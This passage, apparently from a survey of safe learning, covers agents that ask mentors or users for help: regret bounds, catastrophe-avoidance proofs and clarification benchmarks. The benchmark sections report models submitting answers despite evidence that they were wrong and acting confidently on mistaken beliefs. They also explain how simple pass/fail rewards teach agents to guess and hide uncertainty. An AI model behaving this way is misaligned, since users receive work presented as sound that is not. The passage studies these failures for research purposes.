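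Without a mentor's help, an agent cannot guarantee low regret even in a tiny world. Suppose action a gives a reward of 1 every time, while action b leads to a state where the reward is always 0. In a second possible world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in has to choose blindly, and in one of the two worlds it gets no reward after its first step.

Kosoy's agent can delegate a step to a mentor. The mentor must never enter a trap, and in every state must have more than some minimum probability, ε, of taking an action that is best in the long run. In the example, one delegation is enough, because if the mentor takes action a, the agent knows a is not the trap and can take it from then on.

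In general, the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the mentor. It then works as follows:

1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a set period.
2. Before each action, it checks the hypotheses that remain. If the mentor would never take this action here under one of them, the action might lead to a trap, so the agent delegates the step.
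3. It updates the probabilities after every step and discards any hypothesis that falls below a threshold.

The third step lets the agent take small risks. Without it, a single far-fetched hypothesis could make it delegate forever.

If regret is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, its bound is proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). The agent effectively plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. If that horizon grows from ten thousand steps to a hundred million, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises only tenfold, so the mentor handles a rapidly shrinking share of the work.

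The bound also grows with the number of hypotheses, N, roughly as N^1.5. With 100 hypotheses, it is below 1 only for horizons longer than a trillion steps, even if every other factor in it equals 1. The designer must set up the agent for a particular horizon, and the proof covers only worlds with a finite number of states and actions. Cohen and colleagues could not use this approach for a real-world agent because a complex environment may never return to the same state.

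| Agent | When it defers | Reward guarantee | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | When it expects to learn a lot from the mentor | At least the mentor's, in the limit | None for its own steps |
| Pessimistic agent | When the mentor might do much better, or every option could be worthless | At least the mentor's, in the limit | Probably never the first to cause an event its models can detect |
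| Golden Handcuffs | At random but less and less often, and when its expected value is too low | Close to the best of several mentors, at a known rate | Never the first to cause an event that is simple enough for its L |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | When the mentor might never take the action | Close to the best possible policy, at a known rate | Avoids traps with high probability |

### Where the assumptions fail

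All four agents need the true environment to be among their models. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains that this requirement can be met only if the agent can represent more than its environment contains, and that it fails if the environment includes other agents of similar or greater ability. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each tries to learn how the other plays. Alice has a list of strategies Bob might use, but a strategy that copes with all of them may not be on the list. If Bob is as sophisticated as Alice, he may use such a strategy, and she would then have no correct model of him. A human mentor who is learning about the agent while the agent learns about them poses the same problem.

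An agent can instead use hypotheses that describe only part of the environment and plan for the worst in the rest. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested such agents on a simple choice that could involve a trap. They matched or beat ordinary Bayesian agents when most worlds were risky, but had much higher regret when most were fairly safe. Any kind of pessimism has this drawback, so it makes the most sense where traps are common or their consequences are extreme.

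The agent's model of the mentor can also be wrong. According to *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), an agent that assumes its expert is perfect still learns the truth if the expert makes occasional mistakes, though more slowly. A deceptive expert, however, can lead it towards the wrong conclusion. The safety guarantees also depend on the mentors never causing the disaster themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor inherits whatever the agent and the other mentors have already done, so a mentor who would be safe working alone might not be safe when taking over, just as a good surgeon might not be safe taking over halfway through someone else's operation.

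The mentor must also be reachable at every step. Even if the agent's probability of asking falls towards zero, it may never stop asking questions, so somebody has to stay on call for as long as it runs. The pessimistic agent has no rule for what to do when every option could be worthless and nobody replies. The scheduling methods for a teacher who comes and goes don't solve this problem, because they are based on the assumption that waiting only causes delay. If the agent is controlling a moving vehicle, waiting for a reply could itself cause a disaster.

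Finally, these designs assume unlimited computing power. Hutter describes a version of AIXI that considers only programs of up to l bits that run for at most t steps, but its computing time is on the order of t × 2^l, or about 10^30 times t when l is 100. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that brute-force approximations need very rapid growth in computing power to make steady gains in intelligence. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with a very simple set of models. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which may already approximate this kind of reasoning, could learn to be pessimistic in a similar way.

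EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger apply a crude version of the same idea, using several copies of a policy as the plausible models and asking for help when the copies disagree. But the safety proof depends on a model that predicts disaster after an event nobody has seen, and ordinary training data would not lead any of the copies to predict that. Kosoy's method has fewer hypotheses to handle, but *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) points out that the method's Bayesian calculation is also intractable without strong assumptions. This is one reason to look for guarantees that don't require Bayesian inference.

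## Asking for help where a mistake cannot be undone

Most guarantees for learning agents limit the average error. Under a typical one, regret over T steps grows in proportion to √T, so the regret per step shrinks towards zero. Over a million steps, this allows about 1,000 wrong actions, or one in a thousand. The agent still meets the guarantee if one of those actions is giving a fatal dose of a drug.

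Proofs of such guarantees usually assume that no harm is permanent. Some assume that the agent is reset to its starting point after every attempt, and others that it can always return to where it was. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* treats asymptotic optimality as a less obvious form of the same assumption, because this criterion ignores any harm the agent has already done to its own prospects.

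### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make avoiding catastrophe the agent's only goal. They count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. At each step, the agent sees an input, such as an X-ray, and either chooses an action or queries its mentor. The payoff of an action, μ, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product of its payoffs:

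P(no catastrophe) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent with a 0.999 chance of surviving each step has a high average payoff, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of surviving a million steps, it must keep its average risk per step to one in a hundred million.

The agent never sees its payoffs, just as a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and survives does not find out whether the risk was 1% or 50%. The agent therefore learns only by querying the mentor, who always answers according to a fixed policy.

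Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the task length T grows, and they want the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero too. This is possible because the agent knows T in advance and can be more cautious from the start when the task is longer.

The agent also needs a way to apply an answer to inputs it has not asked about. The Bayesian agents with mentors did this by updating probabilities over models of the world, which is rarely practical. Plaut and colleagues instead assume *local generalisation*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If x and x′ are two inputs, each described by n numbers, and m(x) is the mentor's action for x, then:

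|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

For example, a doctor who can safely leave a 3 mm spot alone can probably also leave a 3.1 mm spot that otherwise looks the same. If L is 0.05 per millimetre, using the smaller spot's answer on the larger one adds at most 0.005 to the risk.

### Why a few questions are not enough

Local generalisation alone does not solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose query rate shrinks to zero, worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows. Such an agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when its mentor is certain to avoid one.

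The proof constructs an environment in which most answers are useless elsewhere:

1. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions.
2. The range from 0 to 1 is cut into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which action is safe.
3. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The risk of the other action is zero at the edges of the section and rises to L/(2f) in the middle.

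Both actions are safe at the edges, so the right action can change from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk, and local generalisation therefore holds. But the agent can't use an answer in one section to infer the right action in any other.

Suppose T is a million, L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent makes 100 queries. It learns the safe action in at most 100 sections and has to guess in the other 9,900. About half of its guesses are wrong, so it takes the wrong action on roughly 495,000 steps. The average risk of a wrong action is only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about e^(−495,000/40,000), or four in a million. The agent would do no better if it knew L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance.

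The proof needs enough sections that most go without a query, but few enough that mistakes are dangerous. With 100 sections, the agent could ask once in each and then make no more mistakes. With a million, each wrong action would carry so little risk that the agent would survive about 88% of the time. The proof uses about √(queries × T) sections, or 10,000 in this example, which meets both conditions as the fraction of steps with a query approaches zero.

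### What makes the problem solvable

In this environment, any pattern of safe actions is possible, whereas a real mentor's decisions usually have some structure. Suppose a doctor operates on every spot above a certain size. The agent only has to learn that size, and if the doctor leaves a 5 mm spot alone, the agent can infer that the doctor would leave all smaller spots alone too.

*VC dimension* measures how much freedom a class of policies allows. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. If there are two actions and each policy operates only on spots of at least some minimum size, the VC dimension is 1, because no such policy operates on the smaller of two spots and ignores the larger. For the environment in the proof, it equals the number of sections, which grows without limit as T grows.

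Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension and that the inputs are not too concentrated in any small region. Their second version allows an adversary to choose the inputs, but it requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition. Even the class of policies that set a minimum size fails this condition if the minimum can be any number in a range.

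The agent needs both the learnable class and local generalisation. The class limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and local generalisation makes it possible to limit the harm from each one. If a single wrong action could make catastrophe certain, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible even with a finite VC dimension.

### A weighted vote and a distance check

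The agent starts with a finite list of candidate policies that approximates the whole class, and gives them all the same weight. At each step, it does the following:

1. With a fixed probability p, it queries the mentor and does what the mentor shows. It then reduces the weight of every candidate that would have done something else.
2. If it has not queried, it picks a candidate at random, so that a candidate with twice the weight is twice as likely to be picked, and notes the action that this candidate proposes.
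3. It searches its memory for inputs where the mentor took that same action. If even the closest is more than a set distance away, it queries the mentor, does what the mentor shows, and stores the input and the answer.
4. If a stored input is close enough, it takes the proposed action.

Suppose two of three equally weighted candidates would leave a certain spot alone and the third would operate. The agent then has a one in three chance of proposing to operate. Suppose it queries the mentor, who leaves the spot alone. If the agent then halves the weight of the candidate that disagreed, that candidate's share of the total weight falls from 33% to 20%.

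The distance check depends on the proposed action as well as the situation. Suppose the agent remembers the mentor ignoring a 3 mm spot and operating on a 9 mm one, and it asks for help when the closest example of the proposed action is more than 0.2 mm away. It now sees a 3.1 mm spot. If the chosen candidate proposes ignoring the spot, the closest example is 0.1 mm away, so the agent goes ahead. If the candidate proposes operating, the closest example is 5.9 mm away, so the agent asks. The detector that Izzo and colleagues built for robots would treat both proposals the same, because it checks only whether the situation is familiar.

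Whenever the agent acts without asking, it copies something the mentor did in a situation within the set distance of the current one. Each mistake therefore adds at most L times that distance to the risk, and the total extra risk is at most this amount multiplied by the number of mistakes.

### How many questions this takes

For one input dimension and a million steps, the algorithm queries at random on 10% of steps, or 100,000 times. If the inputs range from 0 to 1, the set distance is 0.0001, and the distance check adds about 10,000 queries. The agent makes about 100 mistakes. If L is 1, each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total extra risk is about 0.01.

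These figures omit constants and logarithms, so they show how the bounds scale, not how often a real agent would ask for help. In the risk bound, the logarithm alone is a factor of about 14 at a million steps.

Ignoring constant factors, the query bound in ten dimensions is about 720,000, or nearly three-quarters of the agent's steps. The extra risk is about 0.52, which is a weak guarantee. Both numbers are large because the agent needs so many examples to have one close to every possible input. With examples spaced a tenth apart, covering a line of length 1 takes ten, but covering a ten-dimensional cube takes ten billion. The algorithm therefore has to accept a much larger distance, about 0.27, which makes each mistake more dangerous. To compensate, it must make more random queries so that it makes fewer mistakes.

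With n dimensions, the number of queries over T steps scales as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and the extra risk as T^(−1/(2n+1)). The share of steps with a query falls slowly as T grows. With ten dimensions, it is still 52% after a trillion steps. With the 64 dimensions that Izzo and colleagues use to represent what a robot sees, it is 95% after a million steps.

### When actions change what happens next

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still be useless, like a car that avoids crashes by never leaving the garage. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the guarantee to cover reward as well, in environments where each action affects which situations come next. It first appeared in February 2025 as *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, and the journal version followed in 2026.

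The agent in this work gets one attempt, with no resets, and may never see the same situation twice. Its regret is the difference between its total reward and the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, every later step in the trap adds to its regret.

The proof builds the agent in three stages:

1. It starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that sees the right action after every step, and shows it only a random sample of k answers out of T. This increases the bound on its errors by a factor of at most T/k. With about 31,600 answers in a million steps, a bound of 10 errors becomes about 316.
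2. It adds the distance check. If the set distance is 0.001 and L is 1, the 316 errors add at most 0.32 to the total risk of catastrophe.
3. It leaves the algorithm unchanged and converts the bound on risk into one on reward. If the extra risk is at most R, the agent's expected reward is at most (T + 1) × R below the mentor's.

In this example, the agent could still lose almost a third of the available reward, but the result improves with time. If the ordinary algorithm still made 10 errors over a trillion steps, the agent would lose at most about 1% of the reward and make random queries on 0.1% of the steps.

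The last stage works because the agent never sees its payoffs, so it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe. Its guarantee therefore covers every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, including definitions based on reaching situations that the mentor would probably have avoided. An agent that avoids all of these situations must stay close to the mentor's path, so it earns nearly the same reward. The factor of T + 1 appears because one departure from that path can spoil all the remaining steps.

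Both the lost reward and the number of queries scale as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table compares the two algorithms over a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Input dimensions | Queries, first algorithm | Queries, extension | Extra risk, first algorithm | Extra risk, extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 373,000 | 178,000 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
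| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The extension asks fewer questions, partly because its settings allow slightly more risk, but it still asks on more than half of the steps when there are ten dimensions. It asks this often because it has to learn about so many different situations, not because mistakes are irreversible. A 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent in its regret bound, even though it covers environments where the agent can always recover.

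Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor, but it needs a finite number of states, so given enough time it could ask the mentor about every one. The extension allows infinitely many states but guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor.

Neither algorithm is ready for practical use. In the one-dimensional example above, a class with a VC dimension of 10 could need a list of up to 10^56 candidates, so avoiding Bayesian inference has not made the calculation feasible. The agent also needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, a measure based on size alone will rate a harmless spot and a dangerous one as nearly identical. Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need to know L or describe every situation explicitly, as long as it gets the distances right, but existing detectors of unfamiliar input are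 far from perfect. The agent might need considerably fewer queries if it began with a set of recorded examples, but the current proof does not cover that case.

### If the mentor is unsafe

The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it is only as good as the mentor. Suppose the mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the mentor has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and an agent with low regret does almost as well. Over a million steps, the mentor's chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Even a completely reckless agent then has a regret below 0.00005, so low regret is no longer evidence that an agent is safe.

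The published version of the first paper partly fixes this by using the logarithm of the ratio of the mentor's chance to the agent's. If the mentor's chance is 1 in 22,000 and the agent's is half of that, the regret is log 2, or about 0.69, so a bad mentor no longer keeps the agent's regret close to zero. The comparison is fairer, but neither the agent nor the mentor is any safer. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

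Asking more questions does not help if the mentor is wrong. The agent cannot see the risks it takes, so it has no evidence against the mentor's answers. Each query makes it copy the mentor more closely, and a safer candidate policy loses weight whenever it differs from the mentor's answer. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes an agent that learns to correct an expert's inaccurate answers by observing its own losses. That is reasonable for forecasts, where the truth soon becomes known, but when a mistake is catastrophic, the agent would learn that the mentor was wrong only after the harm was done.

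### If there is no mentor to ask

Both algorithms also assume that the mentor replies at once. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act, for a reward of 0. Acting gives a reward of at most 1 but can cause an arbitrarily large loss. The agent knows one kind of input for which acting is beneficial, and the reward for acting can change only gradually as inputs become less like that kind.

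They prove that an agent that always acts on its first step, however strange the input, can have infinite expected regret. Their agent acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input. For a million steps, the region has a radius of about 14, so if L is 1, a single action can lose roughly 14 at most, which the agent can make up over the remaining steps. The agent divides the region into small cells and keeps acting in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm.

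Unlike an agent with a mentor, this agent learns from bad experiences, as long as they are small enough. But if every input is far from the familiar one, it cannot safely find out where acting would help, and Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm could do well in that case. Their regret bound also gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows.

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) use a teacher's earlier work instead. Their agent has complete demonstrations from one environment. From a new environment, it has only recordings of the situations the expert met, without the expert's actions. It follows one policy that fits the demonstrations, compares it at each step with a small set of others that also fit, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently. For example, a car trained on dry roads might pull over in a blizzard because one of the other policies would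 drive differently there.

With enough examples, the agent rarely stops in the original environment, and in the new one it does nearly as well as the expert until it stops. The number of policies it needs for comparison does not depend on the task's length. But the guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the agent stops, so it is useful only where stopping is safe.

A crude version of this already helps language models. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models explicit instructions to quit tasks when they lacked confidence. The models' average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. These models had no trusted region or distance check, so the result carries no guarantee, and it depends on the models' ability to detect when a task is beyond their abilities.

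## Testing and training an agent's judgement about asking

There is no proof that agents built on language models will ask for help when they need it, so designers have to measure how well the agents judge when to ask. Ordinary tests are of little use for this because they usually give the agent everything it needs, and when they don't, they reward lucky guesses. A fair test includes tasks that an agent can complete only by asking, and penalises an agent that asks about everything.

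### Removing what nobody could guess

Trinh and colleagues built HiL-Bench (April 2026) by removing or obscuring information in tasks that the best models could already do. In half of the 300 tasks, the agent makes changes to a large software project, and in the other half it answers a question by writing a database query. Each task contains three to five *blockers* (1,131 in total), which are pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that the agent must resolve to complete the task correctly.

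About 42% of the blockers are missing facts. For example, an agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of races without being told how short a quick stop is. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a search for "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

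Each blocker must have one exact answer, and the agent must have no way to find that answer by searching or guessing. This rules out facts such as how many times a program should retry a failed connection, because an experienced programmer would guess three and often be right. The gaps also have to look natural, so the annotators could not leave a "TODO" in the instructions. Each task then goes through two automatic checks. Models that cannot ask may pass it at most 5% of the time, which shows that guessing rarely works. At least one model must pass close to 90% of the time when it has all the answers, which shows that the missing information is the main obstacle.

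Most blockers appear only after the work has started. An agent asked for "overcrowded" schools may see no problem until it finds that the database has no such category. To check this, Trinh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 ask its questions from the task descriptions alone. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could also explore the databases. If all the gaps were visible at the start, an agent could do well by asking a list of questions before every job, and the test would measure little of its judgement during the work.

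A language model simulates the human. It compares each question with the task's list of blockers and returns either the stored answer or "irrelevant question". It treats vague questions as irrelevant, and if a question covers two blockers, it answers only one of them. These fixed rules make the scores repeatable, although a real colleague would often be more generous.

### Scoring the questions

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with a measure called *Ask-F1*, which combines two others. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real blocker. *Recall* is the share of the task's blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

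Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of a task's five blockers has a recall of 80% and a precision of 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so an agent cannot make up for many useless questions by finding most of the blockers. An agent that resolves one blocker with a single question and guesses the rest has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. An agent that resolves four blockers with five questions has an Ask-F1 of 80%.

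Every HiL-Bench task has blockers, so the score does not show how often an agent would interrupt someone when nothing is missing. To measure this, a firm would have to add tasks without blockers and count the agent's questions on those too.

### How the models of early 2026 did

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

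| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Ask-F1 | Software, full information | Software, must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 29.9 |

Claude's pass rate on database tasks fell from 90.7% to 39.3%, even though it found 61% of the blockers, because missing one blocker is enough to fail a task. If an agent had a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, independently of the others, it would find all four in only 14% of attempts. Its chance of finding all four at least once in three attempts would be 36%, close to Claude's result.

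All four models did worse on the software tasks, where none found even half of the blockers. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models have learned a great deal about how programmers usually do things. When a requirement is missing, the models follow common practice without recognising that they have made a choice. A gap in a question about one organisation's database is easier to recognise.

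Ask-F1 and the pass rate can also rank agents differently. Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 on software tasks but the highest pass rate, since needless questions lower Ask-F1 without making the software fail. Scale Labs, which publishes the benchmark's leaderboard, therefore recommends looking at both. The pass rate measures how often the user gets correct work, and Ask-F1 measures how well the agent uses the user's help.

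### Three ways to fail

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked between one and two questions per task on average. More than half of the questions were relevant, but they resolved only 14% to 27% of the blockers. These models typically failed by forming a wrong belief early and acting on it confidently. In a task about mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. In another, it used a database column that the database's own documentation listed as nonexistent. Giving these models the chance to ask changed little because they seldom noticed they had anything to ask.

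Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more than the other models but often failed to act on what it noticed. It asked between four and five questions per task and used up to five times as many tokens as the other models, many of them on exploring without taking the decisive step. It was the only model that sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible, though it might then submit an answer anyway. In one group of 20 failures on database tasks where it could have asked for help, Claude submitted 8 answers despite explicit evidence that they were wrong.

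On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task, and only 36% of them were relevant. Without help, it tended to stall. When it could ask, it went ahead more often, but usually with a mistake in the query.

These descriptions are rough, because another language model produced them by sorting more than 3,600 failed runs, and some of the categories contain fewer than 20 runs. Trinh and colleagues call the patterns stable properties of each model family, but their own later scores suggest that a new version can break the pattern. GPT-5.5 resolved 55% of the blockers in software tasks, about twice as many as GPT-5.4, and passed 32% of these tasks, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5.4. Better programming ability may explain part of the gain, but the model could not have passed a task without resolving its blockers. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, passing 39% of the database tasks, the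 same as its predecessor, and 15% of the software tasks.

### Asking a client before building

Newer models have since taken a different test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CLAR*, used 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent takes the freelancer's role in a process with four stages:

1. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files. It questions a simulated client, who knows the full requirements, until it decides that it is ready.
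2. A supervisor program checks each of the client's replies for errors before the agent sees it.
3. The agent builds the software without further contact, and tests check whether the result meets every requirement.
4. A separate copy of the agent, with the same conversation in memory, answers about five questions on what the client wants.

The last stage distinguishes failures caused by misunderstanding the client from those where the agent understood the client but wrote faulty code. The copy works separately because the questions could otherwise give hints to the agent that builds the software.

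GPT-6 Astra did best, completing 67 of the 100 projects and scoring 87.5% on the questions about requirements. Claude Opus 5 completed 63 and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 60, differences small enough to be due to chance. The weakest of the nine models, GLM-5.3 Flash, completed 39. For two of the cheaper models, Li and colleagues also measured what the conversation with the client was worth:

| Model | No client | After questioning the client | All requirements from the start |
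|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking therefore closed between half and two-thirds of the gap. Most of the remaining gap seems to come from agents stopping their questions too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model, though the agents could work out some of the rest from the files.

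A full explanation did not always lead to correct software. When asked about the requirements afterwards, the agents still got 3% to 6% of them wrong. In another 6% to 8% of all cases, the agent described a requirement correctly but its software failed the test for it. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that its program should report an error if a customer's history was malformed and return an empty result if the history was valid but empty. But the program it wrote converted one kind of malformed history into an empty list, so it reported no error.

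Li and colleagues also let the same two models keep asking questions while writing the code. Completed projects fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash, and both models understood the requirements less well. This may be because the models mixed up old assumptions with new answers as they revised their code. Like the experiments on timing, the result supports asking about the goal before starting work, but stronger models might handle late answers better.

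These scores look much better than those on HiL-Bench, but the two tests measure different skills. SWE-Clar instructs the agent to ask the client about anything important that is unclear, and it does not penalize extra questions. HiL-Bench tests whether the agent notices a gap by itself, which late-2026 models seldom did in PersonaCUABench. These models can conduct a useful interview when told to, but a user cannot rely on them to start one.

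### Counting turns instead of questions

Answering ten separate messages may annoy a person more than answering one message with ten questions. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) therefore measures how quickly coding agents get the information they need. It takes 750 short programming problems and makes three unclear versions of each. One leaves out the goal, another leaves out technical conditions such as a list's sort order, and the third replaces a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". A script answers the agent's questions.

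Their combined score gives full credit for a missing condition that the agent clarifies in the first turn of the conversation, and less for later ones:

score = (1 / number of missing conditions) × Σ 1 / log₂(turn + 1)

The agent gets 0.63 for a condition it clarifies in the second turn and 0.5 for one it clarifies in the third. If four conditions are missing and the agent clarifies two in the first turn, one in the third and one never, it scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625.

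GPT-5-Coder, a model from 2025, recovered 95% of the missing conditions in about 1.5 turns on average, because it grouped its questions. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and took 2.4 turns. It would ask about the type of data, wait for the reply, and only then ask about the sorting order. The average number of turns can be misleading on its own, since it leaves out conditions that the agent never clarifies. Aider, a coding tool running on GPT-5, averaged 1.6 turns but recovered only 40% of the conditions.

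ClarEval also confirms how much the answers matter. An older model, GPT-4o, solved 89% of the clear problems but only 9% of the unclear versions when it had to write code directly. It did worst on problems with vague terms, solving 7%. An agent can notice a missing sorting order more easily than the several meanings of "clean up".

ClarEval rewards an agent for asking many questions in one message, while HiL-Bench addresses only one blocker per answer and penalises broad questions. A designer should choose the measure that fits the teacher. Someone who checks messages twice a day would prefer one complete list, whereas a colleague at the next desk may not mind short questions as problems come up.

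### When the user does not know either

All three tests assume that the person has the answer, which is often not the case. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 conversations between programmers and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that turned out to be necessary. The agent could have worked out about half of the useful later requirements from the project itself.

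Suppose a shop owner sees that payments keep timing out and tells the agent to add a retry. The shop's records show that most of these payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so the agent has to learn it from the records rather than by asking what the owner wants.

Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval, a benchmark of 64 tasks of this kind. Eight leading models scored 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they received the owner's partial instruction instead of a full specification, and GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the least. Feedback on up to four attempts did not close the gap. Often the agent never opened the relevant record, or it fixed only the case the user complained about and missed the general rule.

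HiL-Bench removes every answer that an agent could find by searching, while TiGanEval makes every answer available to an agent that searches. An agent that always asks, or never does, could do well on one and badly on the other. The purchasing agent needs to be able to search and to ask, because some delivery limits are in old records and others are known only to the manager.

*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) introduced Trainee-Bench, which mixes the two. The agent works as an intern in a simulated company, with two to six tasks at a time and some fixed appointments. It has to find passwords, manuals and unwritten rules by reading files or talking to simulated colleagues. The best model, GLM-5, completed 45% of its tasks.

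On a set of hard tasks, GPT-4o passed 24% of the checkpoints alone and 83% with hints from people. Repeated attempts to learn from its own experience added only four percentage points. In another trial, GPT-4o received feedback on one day's work and then did the same kinds of task with different details the next day. Its average score fell from 0.42 to 0.36, apparently because the lessons it wrote down often did not apply to the second day's problems.

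The hints show how much good guidance can help, but they reveal little about the agent's judgement, because people who knew the tasks gave it key insights into how to plan them without it having to ask. An agent that had to recognise its own difficulty and put it into words would probably gain less. A stronger model than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, would also have less room to improve.

### Why rewarding finished work teaches guessing

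Developers usually train agents on tasks with a simple reward, such as 1 if the finished work passes its tests and 0 if it does not. If they trained the purchasing agent this way in an environment where nobody answers questions, it would receive 1 about 72% of the time by guessing a limit of ten days, and 0 whenever it stopped to ask. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so the agent would learn to guess. It would also have no reason to admit that it was unsure, because it would receive 0 for an honest refusal as well as for a confident wrong order.

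Adding someone who answers questions is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose a task has four blockers and an untrained agent asks the right question about each one 10% of the time. It will ask all four in only one attempt in 10,000. In nearly all the others it fails and earns 0, whether it asked three good questions or none, so the reward doesn't reinforce the good ones. The agent needs some credit for each useful question.

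It also needs a reason not to ask all the time. The simplest is a price for each request, and researchers have trained agents with one for years. Kolb, Lang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication*, trained a small program to find objects in a grid by imitating an expert. At each step, a second program, the guide, could send it one of nine short messages. The learner controlled a gate that let the message in (g = 1) or kept it out (g = 0), and it was trained to minimise:

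loss = error in predicting the expert's action + λ × g

With λ at 0.3, opening the gate is worthwhile only if the message reduces the error by more than 0.3. The error is −ln of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action. If a message would raise this probability from 50% to 90%, the error falls from 0.69 to 0.11 and the learner should ask. If it would raise the probability from 80% to 95%, the error falls only from 0.22 to 0.05, and the learner should act alone. The learner picks up this one-step rule for the value of an answer from experience, without calculating it.

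Kolb and colleagues set the gate to start open, so the learner asked at every step at first and could find out how useful the messages were. As it began to ask less, its success rate dropped for a while and then recovered to almost 100%. By the end, it acted alone in about 80% of steps and asked mainly in harder situations, where the message helped most. For example, it stopped asking when the right move was straight ahead but still asked when it had to choose between left and right. In many runs, forcing it to accept a message at every step eventually made it perform worse, probably because it had learned to work without them.

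This method needs an expert's correct action for every step of training, but agents that do office work or write software seldom have step-by-step answers to learn from. The tasks were also very simple, and the guide always replied.

### Rewarding good questions

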